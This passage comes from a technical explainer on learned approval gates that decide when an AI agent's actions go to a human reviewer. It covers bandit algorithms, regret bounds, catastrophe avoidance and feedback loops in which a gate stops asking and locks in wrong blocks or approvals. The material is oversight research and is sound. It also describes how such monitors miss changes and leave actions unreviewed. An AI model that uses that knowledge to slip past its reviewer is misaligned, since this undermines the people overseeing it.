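Su and colleagues balance the two parts by setting Δ in proportion to (d²c(α)/T)^(1/3), which keeps regret to the order of (c(α)d²T²)^(1/3). With eight times as many rounds, Δ should be half as large. The limit on questions then rises about fourfold, so the share of rounds with questions falls by about half.

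This guarantee is at least as good as LinUCB's only if c(α) is at most of the order of d/√T. Su and colleagues note that c(α) can also include a penalty for asking the expert. If that penalty is fixed, the condition fails once T is large enough, and LinUCB, which uses no expert, has the better guarantee. But LinUCB gets its guarantee by trying actions whose rewards it doesn't know, which an approval gate has to avoid.

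### MixUCB's experiments

Su and colleagues ran four tests of about 300 rounds, each with five random seeds. They compared MixUCB with LinUCB and with two linear models fitted in hindsight, one that predicts rewards and one that picks actions directly.

| Test | Choices | Δ | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic linear rewards | 3 | 0.75 | Type III earned about as much as the hindsight models, but Types I and II earned less than LinUCB |
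| Robot picking up 16 kinds of food | 6 | 0.5 | Types I and II did well despite mistakes by the expert |
| Heart disease diagnosis, 297 patients | 2 | 0.625 | Type I earned more than the hindsight model that picks actions |
| Sorting 120 medical images | 6 | 0.625 | The hindsight model that predicts rewards earned 10% as much as the one that picks actions |

In the synthetic test, the expert had α = 1 and often chose badly, which explains the low totals for Types I and II. The choices these two types made without the expert eventually became about as good as those of Type III. Unlike LinUCB, MixUCB never had a very low or negative average reward on the rounds it handled alone. With Types II and III, it stopped querying the expert within 30 rounds.

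On the three real datasets, Types I and II did better than Type III, although Type III gives the learner much more information. Type III learns only from rewards, and in these datasets the rewards were not a weighted sum of the features. A linear model could more easily learn which action the expert would choose. This favors a gate that predicts the reviewer's answer directly over one that first estimates the value of each action.

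The results make MixUCB look somewhat better than it is. Its total reward includes rewards from actions the expert took, and in the two medical tests the simulated expert always gave the correct answer for Types I and II. Su and colleagues also picked a representative Δ for each dataset. For simplicity, they used a single combined confidence set in all experiments, so the tests don't show whether the two intersected sets work well in practice.

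### When the expert can only say yes or no

MixUCB's expert picks the best action and carries it out, whereas an approver only accepts or rejects the one action the agent proposes. A rejection doesn't identify a better action, so the agent has to propose another, which may also need review. If only one of six possible actions is acceptable and the agent proposes them in random order, it takes 3.5 reviews on average to find the acceptable one.

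A yes-or-no answer also carries less information than a choice among six actions. It carries at most 1 bit, compared with up to 2.6, and averages only 0.37 bits if the reviewer approves 93% of requests.

MixUCB also observes a reward for each action it takes alone, and uses it to shrink the set based on rewards. A gate that learns only from review labels gets no feedback on the actions it doesn't send to the reviewer.

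Approvals are more useful than choices in one respect. They show whether an action is acceptable on its own, which the gate's thresholds require. An expert's choice shows only which action is better than the others, so adding 0.2 to every action's value would leave the choice probabilities unchanged. If six migrations are all bad, an expert who has to choose still picks one, but an approver can reject them all.

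### Asking when entropy is high

In *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025), the learner asks for human feedback when the entropy of its policy is above a limit. The policy gives each available action a probability, so high entropy means the policy doesn't clearly favor any one action.

The study tested two ways to use the expert's answer. In action recommendation, the learner takes an action that the expert recommends. In reward manipulation, the learner keeps its own choice but loses a fixed amount of reward if the expert didn't recommend it. An approver's rejection is closer to reward manipulation because it penalizes an action without replacing it, but it also stops the action from running.

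The experiments used three datasets in which the learner picked a correct label for an item, with simulated experts who knew the true labels. Learners with entropy-based feedback had lower regret than two baselines, TAMER and EE-Net, and asked for feedback on fewer than 30% of training steps. But regret didn't reliably fall as the experts became more accurate. The table gives average regret, where lower is better, for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and PPO-LSTM, a version with memory.

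| Learner, dataset and feedback | 20% accurate | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Delicious, recommendation | 111 | 134 | 175 | 137 |
| PPO, Delicious, penalty | 101 | 119 | 127 | 140 |
| PPO, Bibtex, recommendation | 123 | 121 | 121 | 122 |
| PPO, Bibtex, penalty | 121 | 116 | 121 | 121 |
| PPO-LSTM, Media Mill, recommendation | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 38.4 |

On the Delicious dataset, PPO did best with the least accurate expert. Other learners did better with more accurate experts. For instance, the average reward for REINFORCE, a simpler method, rose on Media Mill from 0.09 with a 30% accurate expert to 0.63 with a 90% accurate one.

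Seraj and colleagues suggest that accurate recommendations stop the learner from exploring, while a poor expert's random suggestions make it try more actions. This explanation is plausible for their setup, but it doesn't show that a careless reviewer is harmless. In the recommendation tests, the learner saw the true reward of whatever it tried, so a bad suggestion still produced correct data. An approval gate that learns from review labels uses the reviewer's answers as its data, so a wrong answer trains it on a false label.

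The paper's regret bound is also doubtful. It divides the loss on rounds where the learner asks the expert by a term that grows with log T. But if the learner always follows the expert and the expert is wrong a fixed share of the time, the average loss per question should stay the same however long learning lasts. The paper doesn't derive this part of the bound.

### How many questions are enough?

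The number of questions depends mainly on how many actions are close to a threshold. Suppose the gate sees only one kind of action, with λ = 1 and β = 0.3 as before, and allows it when the lower bound reaches 0.9. If the share of approvals exactly matches the true probability, the gate needs this many answers:

| True approval probability | Answers before the gate allows the action |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 28 |
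| 0.95 | 68 |
| 0.92 | 310 |
| 0.91 | 1,074 |

Near the threshold, halving the distance to it more than triples the number of answers. These extra questions add little to the shop's costs. At 0.91, allowing costs 0.9 on average and asking costs 1, so the 1,074 questions cost only about 107 more than allowing every action would have. But that many questions could easily exhaust a reviewer's patience.

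Selective sampling is the study of learners that see a stream of cases, predict a label for each and decide whether to ask for the true one. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, proposed an algorithm called SAGE. It asks when some model that is consistent with the past answers could reverse the current prediction. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of questions is at most

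T_ε + R × E/ε².

T_ε is the number of unclear cases, where the probabilities of the two most likely labels differ by ε or less. R is an upper bound on how much worse the learner's running predictions are than the best model's. E, the eluder dimension, measures how many cases in a row can each surprise the learner despite the earlier answers. For a linear model with *d* features, R grows as *d* log T and E is proportional to *d*. If no cases are unclear, the learner therefore needs to ask only a few times as many questions to handle a thousand times as many cases.

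SAGE has a single boundary at even odds, while a gate has two thresholds, so the unclear cases for a gate are those with approval probabilities near 0.9 or 0.2. The gate also keeps sending the reviewer actions that fall between the thresholds, however accurate its probability estimates are. If a tenth of the shop's actions are production changes with an approval probability of 0.4, they will require 100 reviews per 1,000 actions indefinitely.

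The gate may have to ask many questions even if all the cases are clear. Suppose the agent has 1,000 rarely used tools, and the reviewer would always reject one of them and always approve the rest. The reviewer's answer about one tool gives almost no information about the others, so the gate may have to ask about nearly all of them. More generally, Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some classes of model, any method that asks fewer than √T questions has a regret of at least √T on some problem, even when every case is clear.

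They also study a learner that chooses one of K labels and learns only whether its choice matches the expert's. The upper limit on the number of questions then contains K × R³ × E²/ε² instead of R × E/ε². With K = 6, R = 5 and E = 3, the numerator rises from 15 to 6,750. The true difference may be much smaller because these are upper limits, but they suggest that a learner with yes-or-no feedback needs many more questions when there are many alternatives. With only two labels, the learner can infer the right one from a "no".

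*Neural Active Learning with Performance Guarantees* (Awasthi, Dann and colleagues, 2021) extends selective sampling to neural networks. Its basic algorithm uses the gradients of a network with fixed random weights as features, as NeuralUCB does with a trained network. It requests a label when its upper estimate is close to 0.5 relative to the confidence width. If at most a share ε^a of cases have a probability within ε of 0.5, where a larger *a* means clearer cases, the number of labels grows as T^(2/(a+2)).

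With *a* = 0, any share of the cases may be unclear, and the learner may need a label for every one. With *a* = 1, at most 10% of cases are within 0.1 of even odds, and 10,000 cases need on the order of 464 labels. With *a* = 2, the share is at most 1%, and the same 10,000 cases need on the order of 100 labels. These figures leave out factors for the network and the complexity of the function it has to learn, which may be large. If the function is too complex for the network, the guarantee gives no useful bound. Awasthi and colleagues give a version that works out the complexity as it learns, but the designer still has to supply a value for *a*.

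Without an assumption about how many cases are clear, a learner that chooses which labels to request needs, in the worst case, as many as one that doesn't (*Interactive Machine Learning*, 2025). Zhu (2022), in *Active Learning with Neural Networks*, shows that even without that assumption, a learner that can decline unclear cases needs a number of labels that grows only with a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the target error. But when an approval gate declines to decide, the action goes to the reviewer, so the reviewer is interrupted for every declined case as well as for the labels used for learning.

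Experiments show more modest gains from one query rule over another. *Neural Active Learning Meets the Partial Monitoring Framework* (2024) tested the neural method NeuralCBP on three yes-or-no datasets, using 25 random splits of each. NeuralCBP beat all the alternatives on 10, 14 and 10 of the 25 splits. It needed fewer expert answers for similar accuracy, but results varied greatly between splits, and on one dataset several simpler rules had about the same average regret.

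A fixed limit on uncertainty also doesn't account for how often an answer will be useful. In *Active Cost-aware Labeling of Streaming Data* (2023), the learner requests a label when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold that rises with the cost of a label and falls with the number of arrivals. MixUCB's formula for Δ likewise gives a lower threshold when the learner expects more rounds. The shop's gate could set a lower threshold for a deployment tool that the agent uses every day than for a script it will run twice.

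## What do the regret and reward guarantees promise?

MixUCB's theorems limit both how many questions the learner asks and its regret, which is the total reward it loses. Most bandit guarantees are upper limits on regret that hold for every problem meeting certain assumptions.

### The linear bound

For a linear bandit with *d* features, the upper bound on regret over *T* decisions is proportional to *d*√*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors. *HR-Bandit* (Cao, Gao and Keyvanshokooh, 2024) proves a bound of this type for a variant of LinUCB. LinUCB picks the choice with the highest upper confidence bound on reward, so if the confidence intervals are valid, its regret in any round is at most a small multiple of the interval width for that choice. Each observed reward narrows the intervals for similar choices, so they can't stay wide for long.

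Suppose 20 features each stand for one kind of action, and each kind comes up 500 times. With λ = 1, the width factor after *n* answers about a kind is 1/√(n + 1). These factors add up to about 43 for each kind and about 870 for all 20, which is close to 2√(dT). The limit on regret multiplies this total by β, which has to grow roughly with √d for the bounds to hold for all the weights at once, so √(dT) becomes d√T.

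With d = 20 and T = 10,000, the bound d√T is 2,000, or 0.2 per decision. If a false allow counts as a loss of 1, equivalent to L = 10 reviews, then 0.2 is equivalent to two reviews. Asking about every action requires only one review per decision, so the bound is weaker than a guarantee the shop could have without any learning. The bound per decision falls to 0.01 only after four million decisions, or almost 11 years at 1,000 actions a day.

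Constants and logarithms make the bound weaker still. Cao and colleagues' formula has an extra factor of √K because each of their K choices has its own weights. Even with a single set of weights, features and weights of length at most 1, and a 5% chance of failure, the formula limits regret over 10,000 decisions to about 19,600, nearly twice the maximum possible loss. The limit falls below the maximum possible loss only after more than 62,000 decisions. Actual regret may be far lower, because the bound has to hold for even the hardest problem of its kind.

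LinUCB's bound also assumes a reward in every round, and a gate doesn't observe one every round. But the same argument works for the cautious rule with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.2. If the bounds are valid, the gate allows or blocks an action only when the expected loss is no higher than that of asking, so all of its regret comes from unnecessary questions. When it asks about an action with *p* above 0.9, the lower bound is below 0.9, so *p* is at most two widths above the threshold. The question adds regret of at most 20 times the width, in units of one review. Every question brings a label that narrows the widths, so the total regret again grows as d√T.

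### How the cost of a review changes the rate

This argument depends on asking having the lowest expected loss for some approval probabilities. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* shows that in games with two hidden outcomes, such as approve and reject, the worst-case regret of the best method is either zero or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T, except in some degenerate games. Theorists call these four classes trivial, easy, hard and hopeless, in that order. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes gathering information as adding a little regret in an easy game and a lot in a hard one.

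The formal test for an easy game is local observability. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) explains that a learner in such a game can compare two competing choices using only observations from choices that perform at least as well as those two. The gate's costs can put it in three of the four classes:

- With c = 1, L = 10 and V = 5, the gate has to compare allowing with asking near p = 0.9, and blocking with asking near p = 0.2. Asking is one of the two choices each time and provides the label, so the game is easy.
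- With c = 4, which is above the cutoff of 3.33, the gate has to compare allowing with blocking near p = 0.667. Neither provides a label. Asking does, but it costs at least 0.67 more than the better of the two, so the game is hard.
- With no reviewer and no visible outcomes, the game is hopeless.

The rates follow from how much each question wastes. If an action in the easy game has an approval probability *p* = 0.9 + ε, the gate needs on the order of 1/ε² answers to determine that *p* is above the threshold. Each question wastes 10ε, so the total waste is about 10/ε. The waste can't exceed 10εT, even if the gate asks every time. The worst case is ε = 1/√T, where both limits are 10√T.

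In the hard game, each question adds at least 0.67 to the regret, however close *p* is to the threshold. Detecting a difference of ε still takes about 1/ε² questions, while wrongly choosing to allow or block adds 15ε for each of T actions. These two sources of regret balance when ε is proportional to T^(−1/3), which makes both proportional to T^(2/3).

| Decisions, T | √T | T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|
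| 1,000 | 32 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 464 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Much of this also holds for gates that use features. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves the same four rates, up to logarithmic factors, for linear games with a finite number of choices. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) extends the T^(2/3) limit to games with contexts, under an extra condition on how informative the available choices are.

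The theory is less complete when costs depend on the context. Suppose a review costs 4, and a false allow costs 10 in the test workspace and 200 in production. The cutoff VL/(V + L) is then 3.33 for test actions and 4.88 for production actions. The review cost is above the first cutoff and below the second, so the gate faces a hard game in the test workspace and an easy one in production. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018), which completed the classification of finite games, left open the related question of whether a learner in a hard game can achieve √T regret when only an easy part of that game comes up. T^(2/3) regret is therefore the safer assumption for a gate with mixed costs.

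### Neural bounds and effective dimension

A neural network may have hundreds of thousands of weights, so a bound proportional to the number of weights would be useless. Zhou and colleagues replace that number with an effective dimension:

d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

H is a table with a row and a column for each choice in each round. Each entry is the similarity between two choices, calculated from the gradients of an extremely wide network. The effective dimension, d̃, is roughly the number of different kinds of context the network has to learn about. If the reward function is simple enough for the network, NeuralUCB's regret over T rounds is at most of order d̃√T. In the linear case, this bound reduces to the one for linear bandits.

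With one context per round, λ = 1 and T = 10,000, the effective dimension is close to 1 if all the contexts are nearly identical. If they fall into 20 equally common, unrelated kinds, it is 13.5, which gives a regret limit of 1,350. If all the contexts are unrelated, it is about 753 and the limit is about 75,000, which is more than the 10,000 that 10,000 decisions can lose at most.

Zhou and colleagues note that the effective dimension grows only logarithmically with T in several special cases. Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, show that it can grow much faster. The proof for NeuralUCB assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least some positive number λ₀, so every context adds something new. If λ₀ stays fixed as T grows, each context adds at least log(1 + λ₀/λ) to the numerator of the effective dimension, which makes the effective dimension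 grow almost in proportion to T. A larger λ would reduce it but increase another term in the regret bound. Deb and colleagues prove that for some reward functions, the whole bound grows at least in proportion to T, whatever the value of λ. They find the same problem in the bound for Neural Thompson Sampling.

Deb and colleagues' proof has a flaw that is easy to repair. It uses a list of rewards that forms a 45-degree angle with every eigenvector of H, which is impossible when H has more than two eigenvectors. But they add that the result needs only a minimum overlap with each eigenvector, and a long list of rewards can satisfy that.

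The result concerns only the bound. NeuralUCB still had low regret in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, but their theorem doesn't explain why. One step of the proof also requires the network's width to grow at least as fast as T⁷, where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is 10²⁸ units per layer before constants, while the network in their synthetic tests had 20. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the required width is probably larger than necessary.

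Regret bounds based on online regression can avoid the effective dimension. The learner predicts each reward just before seeing it, and its prediction regret R is its total squared error minus that of the best model in hindsight. SquareCB, the inverse-gap method described earlier, has bandit regret of order √(KTR). Standard results for wide networks give R of order √T, so the bandit regret is of order √K × T^(3/4).

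Deb and colleagues reduce R to the order of log T by adding a small random disturbance to the network's output, which gives the training loss a single minimum. Their algorithm NeuSquareCB then has regret of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. For three choices and 10,000 rounds, this is 173, compared with 1,732 from the standard results. A second version, NeuFastCB, has a regret limit of order √(KL*) + K, where L* is the total loss of the best policy. In the shop's example of 100 prompts, the better policy had a loss equal to 20 reviews, or 2 on a scale where a false allow counts as 1. At that rate, L* would be 200 over 10,000 prompts, and the limit would be about 27.

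These limits hold even if an adversary chooses the contexts, which is useful because an agent may propose very different actions from one week to the next. But like SquareCB, both algorithms need the loss of every choice they make, which a gate doesn't get. The proofs also still need very wide networks and a positive λ₀. A positive λ₀ rules out identical contexts, but a coding agent may run the same test command dozens of times a day.

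### Staying close to a baseline

A regret bound covers the total over all rounds, so a learner can do badly at first and make up for it later. A conservative bandit must also keep its cumulative reward above a set fraction, such as 90%, of what a known baseline policy would have earned by that point, in every round.

*Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) uses costs instead of rewards and requires that the learner's total expected cost never exceed 1 + α times the baseline's. In each round, the learner draws a choice by inverse-gap weighting and checks whether the constraint would still hold if it made that choice, with a margin for estimation error. It makes the choice if the check passes and follows the baseline otherwise.

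A natural baseline for an approval gate is to ask about every action, with a loss of 1 each time. Suppose α = 0.1, so the gate's total loss must stay within 1.1 times the baseline's. Suppose also that the reviewer would always give the same answer for a given action, so running it unreviewed adds a loss of either 0 or 10. After 89 questions, the gate's total loss is 89. A false allow on the 90th action would raise it to 99, exactly 1.1 times the baseline's 90, so this is the first action the gate can risk running unreviewed.

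If that action and the next 999 unreviewed ones are all acceptable, the gate's total loss is still only 89, while the baseline's would be 1,089. The gate could then make 124 false allows in a row without breaking the constraint. A conservative bandit constrains the running total, so each success increases the amount it may lose later.

The cautious rule gives stronger protection. As long as its confidence bounds hold, it allows or blocks an action only when the expected cost is at most 1, so it meets the constraint with α = 0 and never accumulates a budget for mistakes.

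A designer who states the constraint as a fraction of reward can also loosen it just by adding a constant to every reward. Suppose each action's reward is 10 minus its cost. If asking has a reward of 9, 90% of that is 8.1, so the gate's average cost can be as high as 1.9 per action, compared with 1.1 under the cost version with α = 0.1.

The constraint also slows learning. The limit on how many rounds the learner spends on the baseline grows roughly as 1/α if the baseline is always clearly worse than the best choice. But for a gate, asking is sometimes the best choice, and Deb and colleagues' formula then grows as 1/α². With three choices, α = 0.1 and costs scaled so that asking costs 0.1, the limit is above 30,000 rounds even without constant factors. They also assume that the learner knows the baseline's expected cost, which is reasonable here if a review costs about the same each time.

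### Guarantees with a fallible human

Cao and colleagues' HR-Bandit combines LinUCB with advice from a human expert. In the main example, a doctor recommends both a treatment and a change in the patient's condition, such as lower blood sugar, that would make the treatment work better. The algorithm makes the recommendation alone when its uncertainty is low. Otherwise, it gets the doctor's recommendation and uses the data so far to choose between that and its own.

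The method has three guarantees. Good advice lowers regret in the early rounds, the algorithm consults the human only a limited number of times, and bad advice doesn't worsen the rate at which regret grows. Apart from logarithms, regret is at most of order

min{ηT, d√(KT)},

where η reflects the quality of the human's decisions and acts like an average loss per round. With 20 features, three choices and 10,000 rounds, the second term is 3,464. If η is 0.05, the first term is 500, so the expert improves the guarantee a great deal. If η is 0.5, the first term is 5,000, and the limit is the same as without an expert. Over a million rounds, even the expert with η = 0.05 no longer lowers the limit, because the algorithm can learn enough by itself.

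Cao and colleagues make no assumption about how the expert behaves, whereas MixUCB assumes the expert's mistakes follow a particular formula. But HR-Bandit can recover from bad advice only because it receives data on patients' outcomes. A gate that learns only from review labels has no outcome data to check the reviewer against. It also shouldn't override a rejection based on its own predictions, as HR-Bandit can with a doctor's recommendation.

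### Low regret and a single disaster

Regret is a sum, so it doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A √T bound permits a regret of 1,000 after a million actions, an average of 0.001 per action. One gate could reach that total by requesting 1,000 needless reviews. Another could reach it by requesting none but letting the agent delete the shop's orders, a loss equal to that of 1,000 reviews.

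Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make a more general objection in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. A guarantee that average regret goes to zero permits any number of mistakes, however severe, if there are enough rounds. Such a guarantee makes sense only if the learner can make up for any mistake later.

They therefore measure the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, in every round. This is the product of the probabilities of avoiding one in each round. If each of 10,000 actions has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the average loss is only 0.01, but the chance of avoiding one throughout is 0.99^10,000, or practically zero. Even with a 0.01% chance per action, the chance of avoiding one throughout is only 37%.

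### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the learner can ask a mentor, who answers with the choice they would make. The learner never sees how risky a choice was, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. This model suits an approval gate well, where the mentor would choose whether to run or refuse the proposed action.

Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. They want total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the share of rounds in which the learner asks questions also approaches zero.

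They first prove that, in general, a learner cannot ask few questions and still be about as likely as its mentor to avoid catastrophe. Suppose each situation is described by a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two choices is always safe. The other choice carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Over a million decisions, a learner that asks 1,000 questions gets information about at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and makes about 450,000 wrong choices, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while a mentor who knows the safe choices faces no risk.

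The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy is simple enough for an ordinary online learner, in a technical sense that rules out an unlimited number of independent sections. The learner then follows these steps:

1. It predicts the mentor's choice with a standard learning algorithm, which it trains on the answers to questions it asks at random.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor made that same choice.
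3. If that situation is close enough, it follows its prediction. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor says.

For a gate, this means running an action without review only if the reviewer has approved a sufficiently similar one. This similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be, while the number of mistakes is limited by the prediction.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general proof with slightly different rates. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the limit on added risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)) and the limit on questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 1 and T = 1,000,000 decisions, the learner makes on the order of 32 mistakes, each with a risk of about 0.001, for a total of 0.032. The total risk can fall as the number of decisions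 rises because the similarity check is stricter when the learner will run for longer.

| Numbers describing a situation, n | Order of added risk | Order of questions per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 316,000 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 720,000 |

With 20 features, the guarantee is of little practical use. The gate would ask about most actions, and the constants and logarithms could easily raise the limit on risk above 1. By the same formula, the share of actions it asks about would fall to 1% only after 10⁸⁴ decisions. The result shows that a learner can become both safer and more independent over time, but a designer can benefit from it only by describing actions with very few features.

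The similarity check also depends on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. The mentor's choice in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, with the difference in risk at most proportional to the distance between the situations. The learner has to measure the distance to earlier cases, but it doesn't have to be given the rate at which risk changes with distance. If the description leaves out the target database, the distance between the shop's test and production migrations can be zero even though their risks differ, which violates the assumption. Plaut and colleagues make the same point about X-rays. If cancer risk jumps when a spot exceeds 3 mm, a good description shouldn't treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar.

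The mentor's safety also matters, because the learner's record only approaches the mentor's. In the earlier example of the deleted backup, a gate that always matched the reviewer's decisions would have zero regret.

The 2025 paper also removes one of the main simplifications of a bandit by covering environments where a choice affects later situations and some changes are permanent. It compares the learner with a mentor who started from the same point and made their own choices. If an early migration destroys data, the learner's regret includes everything the shop can no longer do as a result. A weaker measure would compare the two only from the damaged state onward, where the mentor couldn't do any better. Under similar assumptions, the paper proves that both the average regret and the share of questions still go to zero. Its authors believe this is the first such result for environments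 with infinitely many possible situations.

### What the bounds assume

The first assumption the guarantees share is that losses have a known maximum, and the bounds grow in proportion to it. If a false allow can be as bad as 10,000 reviews instead of 10, the linear bound of 0.2 times the maximum loss rises from 2 reviews per decision to 2,000. Plaut and colleagues avoid assigning a numerical loss to catastrophe, but their measure treats all catastrophes as equally bad, whether the shop loses one order or the whole database.

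The second assumption is realizability, or a similar condition. The linear bound requires approval probabilities to be a weighted sum of the features, and Plaut and colleagues require the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the learner knows in advance. The earlier gate without a combined feature for production deletions violated this assumption. It would lose 10 reviews on every such deletion, so its regret would grow in proportion to the number of deletions, regardless of the rate in the theorem.

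The third assumption is that the reviewer's standards stay the same. Both papers by Deb allow an adversary to choose the contexts, but they assume that the expected loss of a given choice in a given context is fixed. Plaut and colleagues' model likewise assumes a fixed mentor policy. Partial-monitoring results for adversarial games don't need this assumption, but they compare the learner with the best single choice for all rounds, such as always asking, which is a weak standard for a gate. If the reviewer's approval rate for test edits fell from 99% to 50%, a gate that had learned to allow them would lose the equivalent of four more reviews per edit than if it asked. Its estimate of the approval rate would stay at 99% because it no longer asks about test edits.

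## How can a gate lock in its own past decisions?

When a gate blocks or allows a kind of action automatically, the reviewer no longer judges it, so the gate gets no new labels and its estimate stops changing. A wrongful block prevents useful work, though somebody may notice that the agent keeps taking detours. A wrongful approval may cause damage that nobody traces back to the gate.

### Four rejections in a row

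Suppose the shop's gate keeps a separate record for each kind of action. It starts with a uniform prior, which treats every approval probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *k* approvals in *n* answers, its average estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and it blocks the action when that estimate is below 0.2. If the first three answers are rejections, the estimate is exactly 0.2, so the gate asks again. A fourth rejection lowers the estimate to 1/6, and the gate starts blocking.

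If the reviewer would approve half of these actions, the probability that the first four answers are all rejections is 0.5⁴, or one in 16. The gate can also cross the threshold later, for example after one approval and eight rejections, which raises the total probability of crossing it to about one in 14. The last column of the table compares blocking with asking, again with a loss of 1 for a review and 5 for a wrongful block.

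| True approval probability | First four answers are all rejections | Gate starts blocking at some point | Extra loss per blocked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 7.2% | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.5 |

If the gate asks no further questions, the block is permanent. If the true probability is 0.5, blocking the next 1,000 actions of that kind loses the shop the equivalent of 1,500 more reviews than asking about each one would. If the agent has 40 such kinds of action, the gate will permanently block about three of them.

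The earlier linear gate with separate features started blocking after only two rejections. If the reviewer's true probability of approving an action is 0.5, this would happen one time in four. A cautious designer could require 14 opening rejections before blocking, since a reviewer who approves 20% of these actions would reject 14 in a row less than 5% of the time. At a true probability of 0.5, that many occur about once in 16,000 cases, and the extra questions take little of the reviewer's time.

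Waiting longer protects the shop only against bad luck at the start. Suppose the reviewer rejects every production migration because the shop has no backups, and the gate correctly learns to block them. If the shop then sets up nightly backups, the reviewer would approve most migrations. But the gate blocks them before the reviewer sees them, so it gets no new decisions to learn from and keeps blocking them.

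### Nine approvals in a row

The same gate allows an action when its estimate is above 0.9. If the first nine reviews all end in approval, the estimate reaches 10/11, which is high enough. When the true approval probability is 0.8, this happens 13% of the time, and the total rises to 19% when we include cases where the estimate first passes 0.9 later. If a false allow has a loss of 10, each action the gate then allows has an expected loss of 2, twice the loss from a review.

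This loop will start much more often than the blocking loop, because users approve more than 90% of requests. Automatic approval is usually correct, but without the reviewer's answers, the gate can't detect a change in the reviewer's standards, as in the earlier example of the test edits, or a new use of a familiar tool that the features don't describe. An accident might alert a person, who could then change the gate by hand.

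### Ou's test of where to ask

A gate that asks only when its estimate is between the two thresholds is exposed to both loops. In Ou's simulation, such a gate did slightly worse than one that asked as many questions at random. The sudden drop in the simulated reviewer's trust could have explained this, so Ou repeated the comparison with and without the drop. Ou ran each version five times and scored each gate by the share of actions it judged correctly before seeing any answer.

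| Simulated reviewer | Asks between the thresholds | Asks at random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable standards | 80.6% | 83.9% | −3.3 points |
| Abrupt change | 75.8% | 76.2% | −0.4 points |

According to Ou, the gate stops querying the reviewer about any region where it has become confident, so it never refreshes its estimate there. If the reviewer's standards then change without warning, the gate doesn't detect the change. Old answers lose weight over time in Ou's model, but this doesn't by itself trigger new queries. Random queries still reach the regions where the gate is confident.

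The results only partly support this diagnosis. If outdated estimates were the main problem, the gap should have been larger when the standards changed, but it was smaller. When the standards were stable, confident mistakes from the early answers could still explain a gap, though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

The differences may also be due to chance. In Ou's earlier comparison, the scores had standard deviations of 2.2 and 4.2 points across runs. If the new runs varied as much and were independent, each difference would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. Ou acknowledges that the sizes of the differences are noisy and relies on the fact that random questions never did worse. This is weak evidence, because three comparisons would all favor the same method a quarter of the time even if the methods were equally good.

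The test also measured only how well the gate learned. A gate that selects actions for review purely at random leaves many doubtful ones unreviewed, so it would be a poor rule for daily use even if it learned a little faster.

### Selective labels in lending

Banks have the blocking loop too, because a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Such data has selective labels, meaning that past decisions determined which cases received a label. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) credits the term to 2017 work by Lakkaraju and others.

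Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank using real distributions of American FICO credit scores. The bank makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It doesn't know how scores relate to repayment, so it starts by lending only to applicants above a cutoff score. It then fits a logistic model to the repayments and lends to anyone with a predicted repayment probability above 0.7. The researchers repeated this for starting cutoffs from 500 to 800, sampled 10,000 scores each time, and tested the resulting rules on a million simulated applicants.

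With lenient starting scores, the bank could learn a nearly optimal rule. With starting scores of 650 or more, the learned rules were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected, probably because nearly everyone above such a score repays, so the data contains little information about where lending stops being profitable. The shop's 300 approvals, which included no rejections, had a similar weakness.

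Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining may not help. If the first rule is too strict and each update still refuses everyone refused before, the bank never reaches the best rule. Some common learning methods behave this way when their model makes no errors on the labeled cases, because they change a model only in response to errors. If each update has a small chance of approving someone new, failure is no longer certain but can remain likely for many updates. For example, if that chance is 0.1%, the bank still has at least a 90% chance of not having the best rule after about 100 updates.

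The proof doesn't cover every gate. In a model with shared features, answers about one kind of action can change the estimate for another, which could reopen a blocked kind. But the designer can't count on the right related action coming up.

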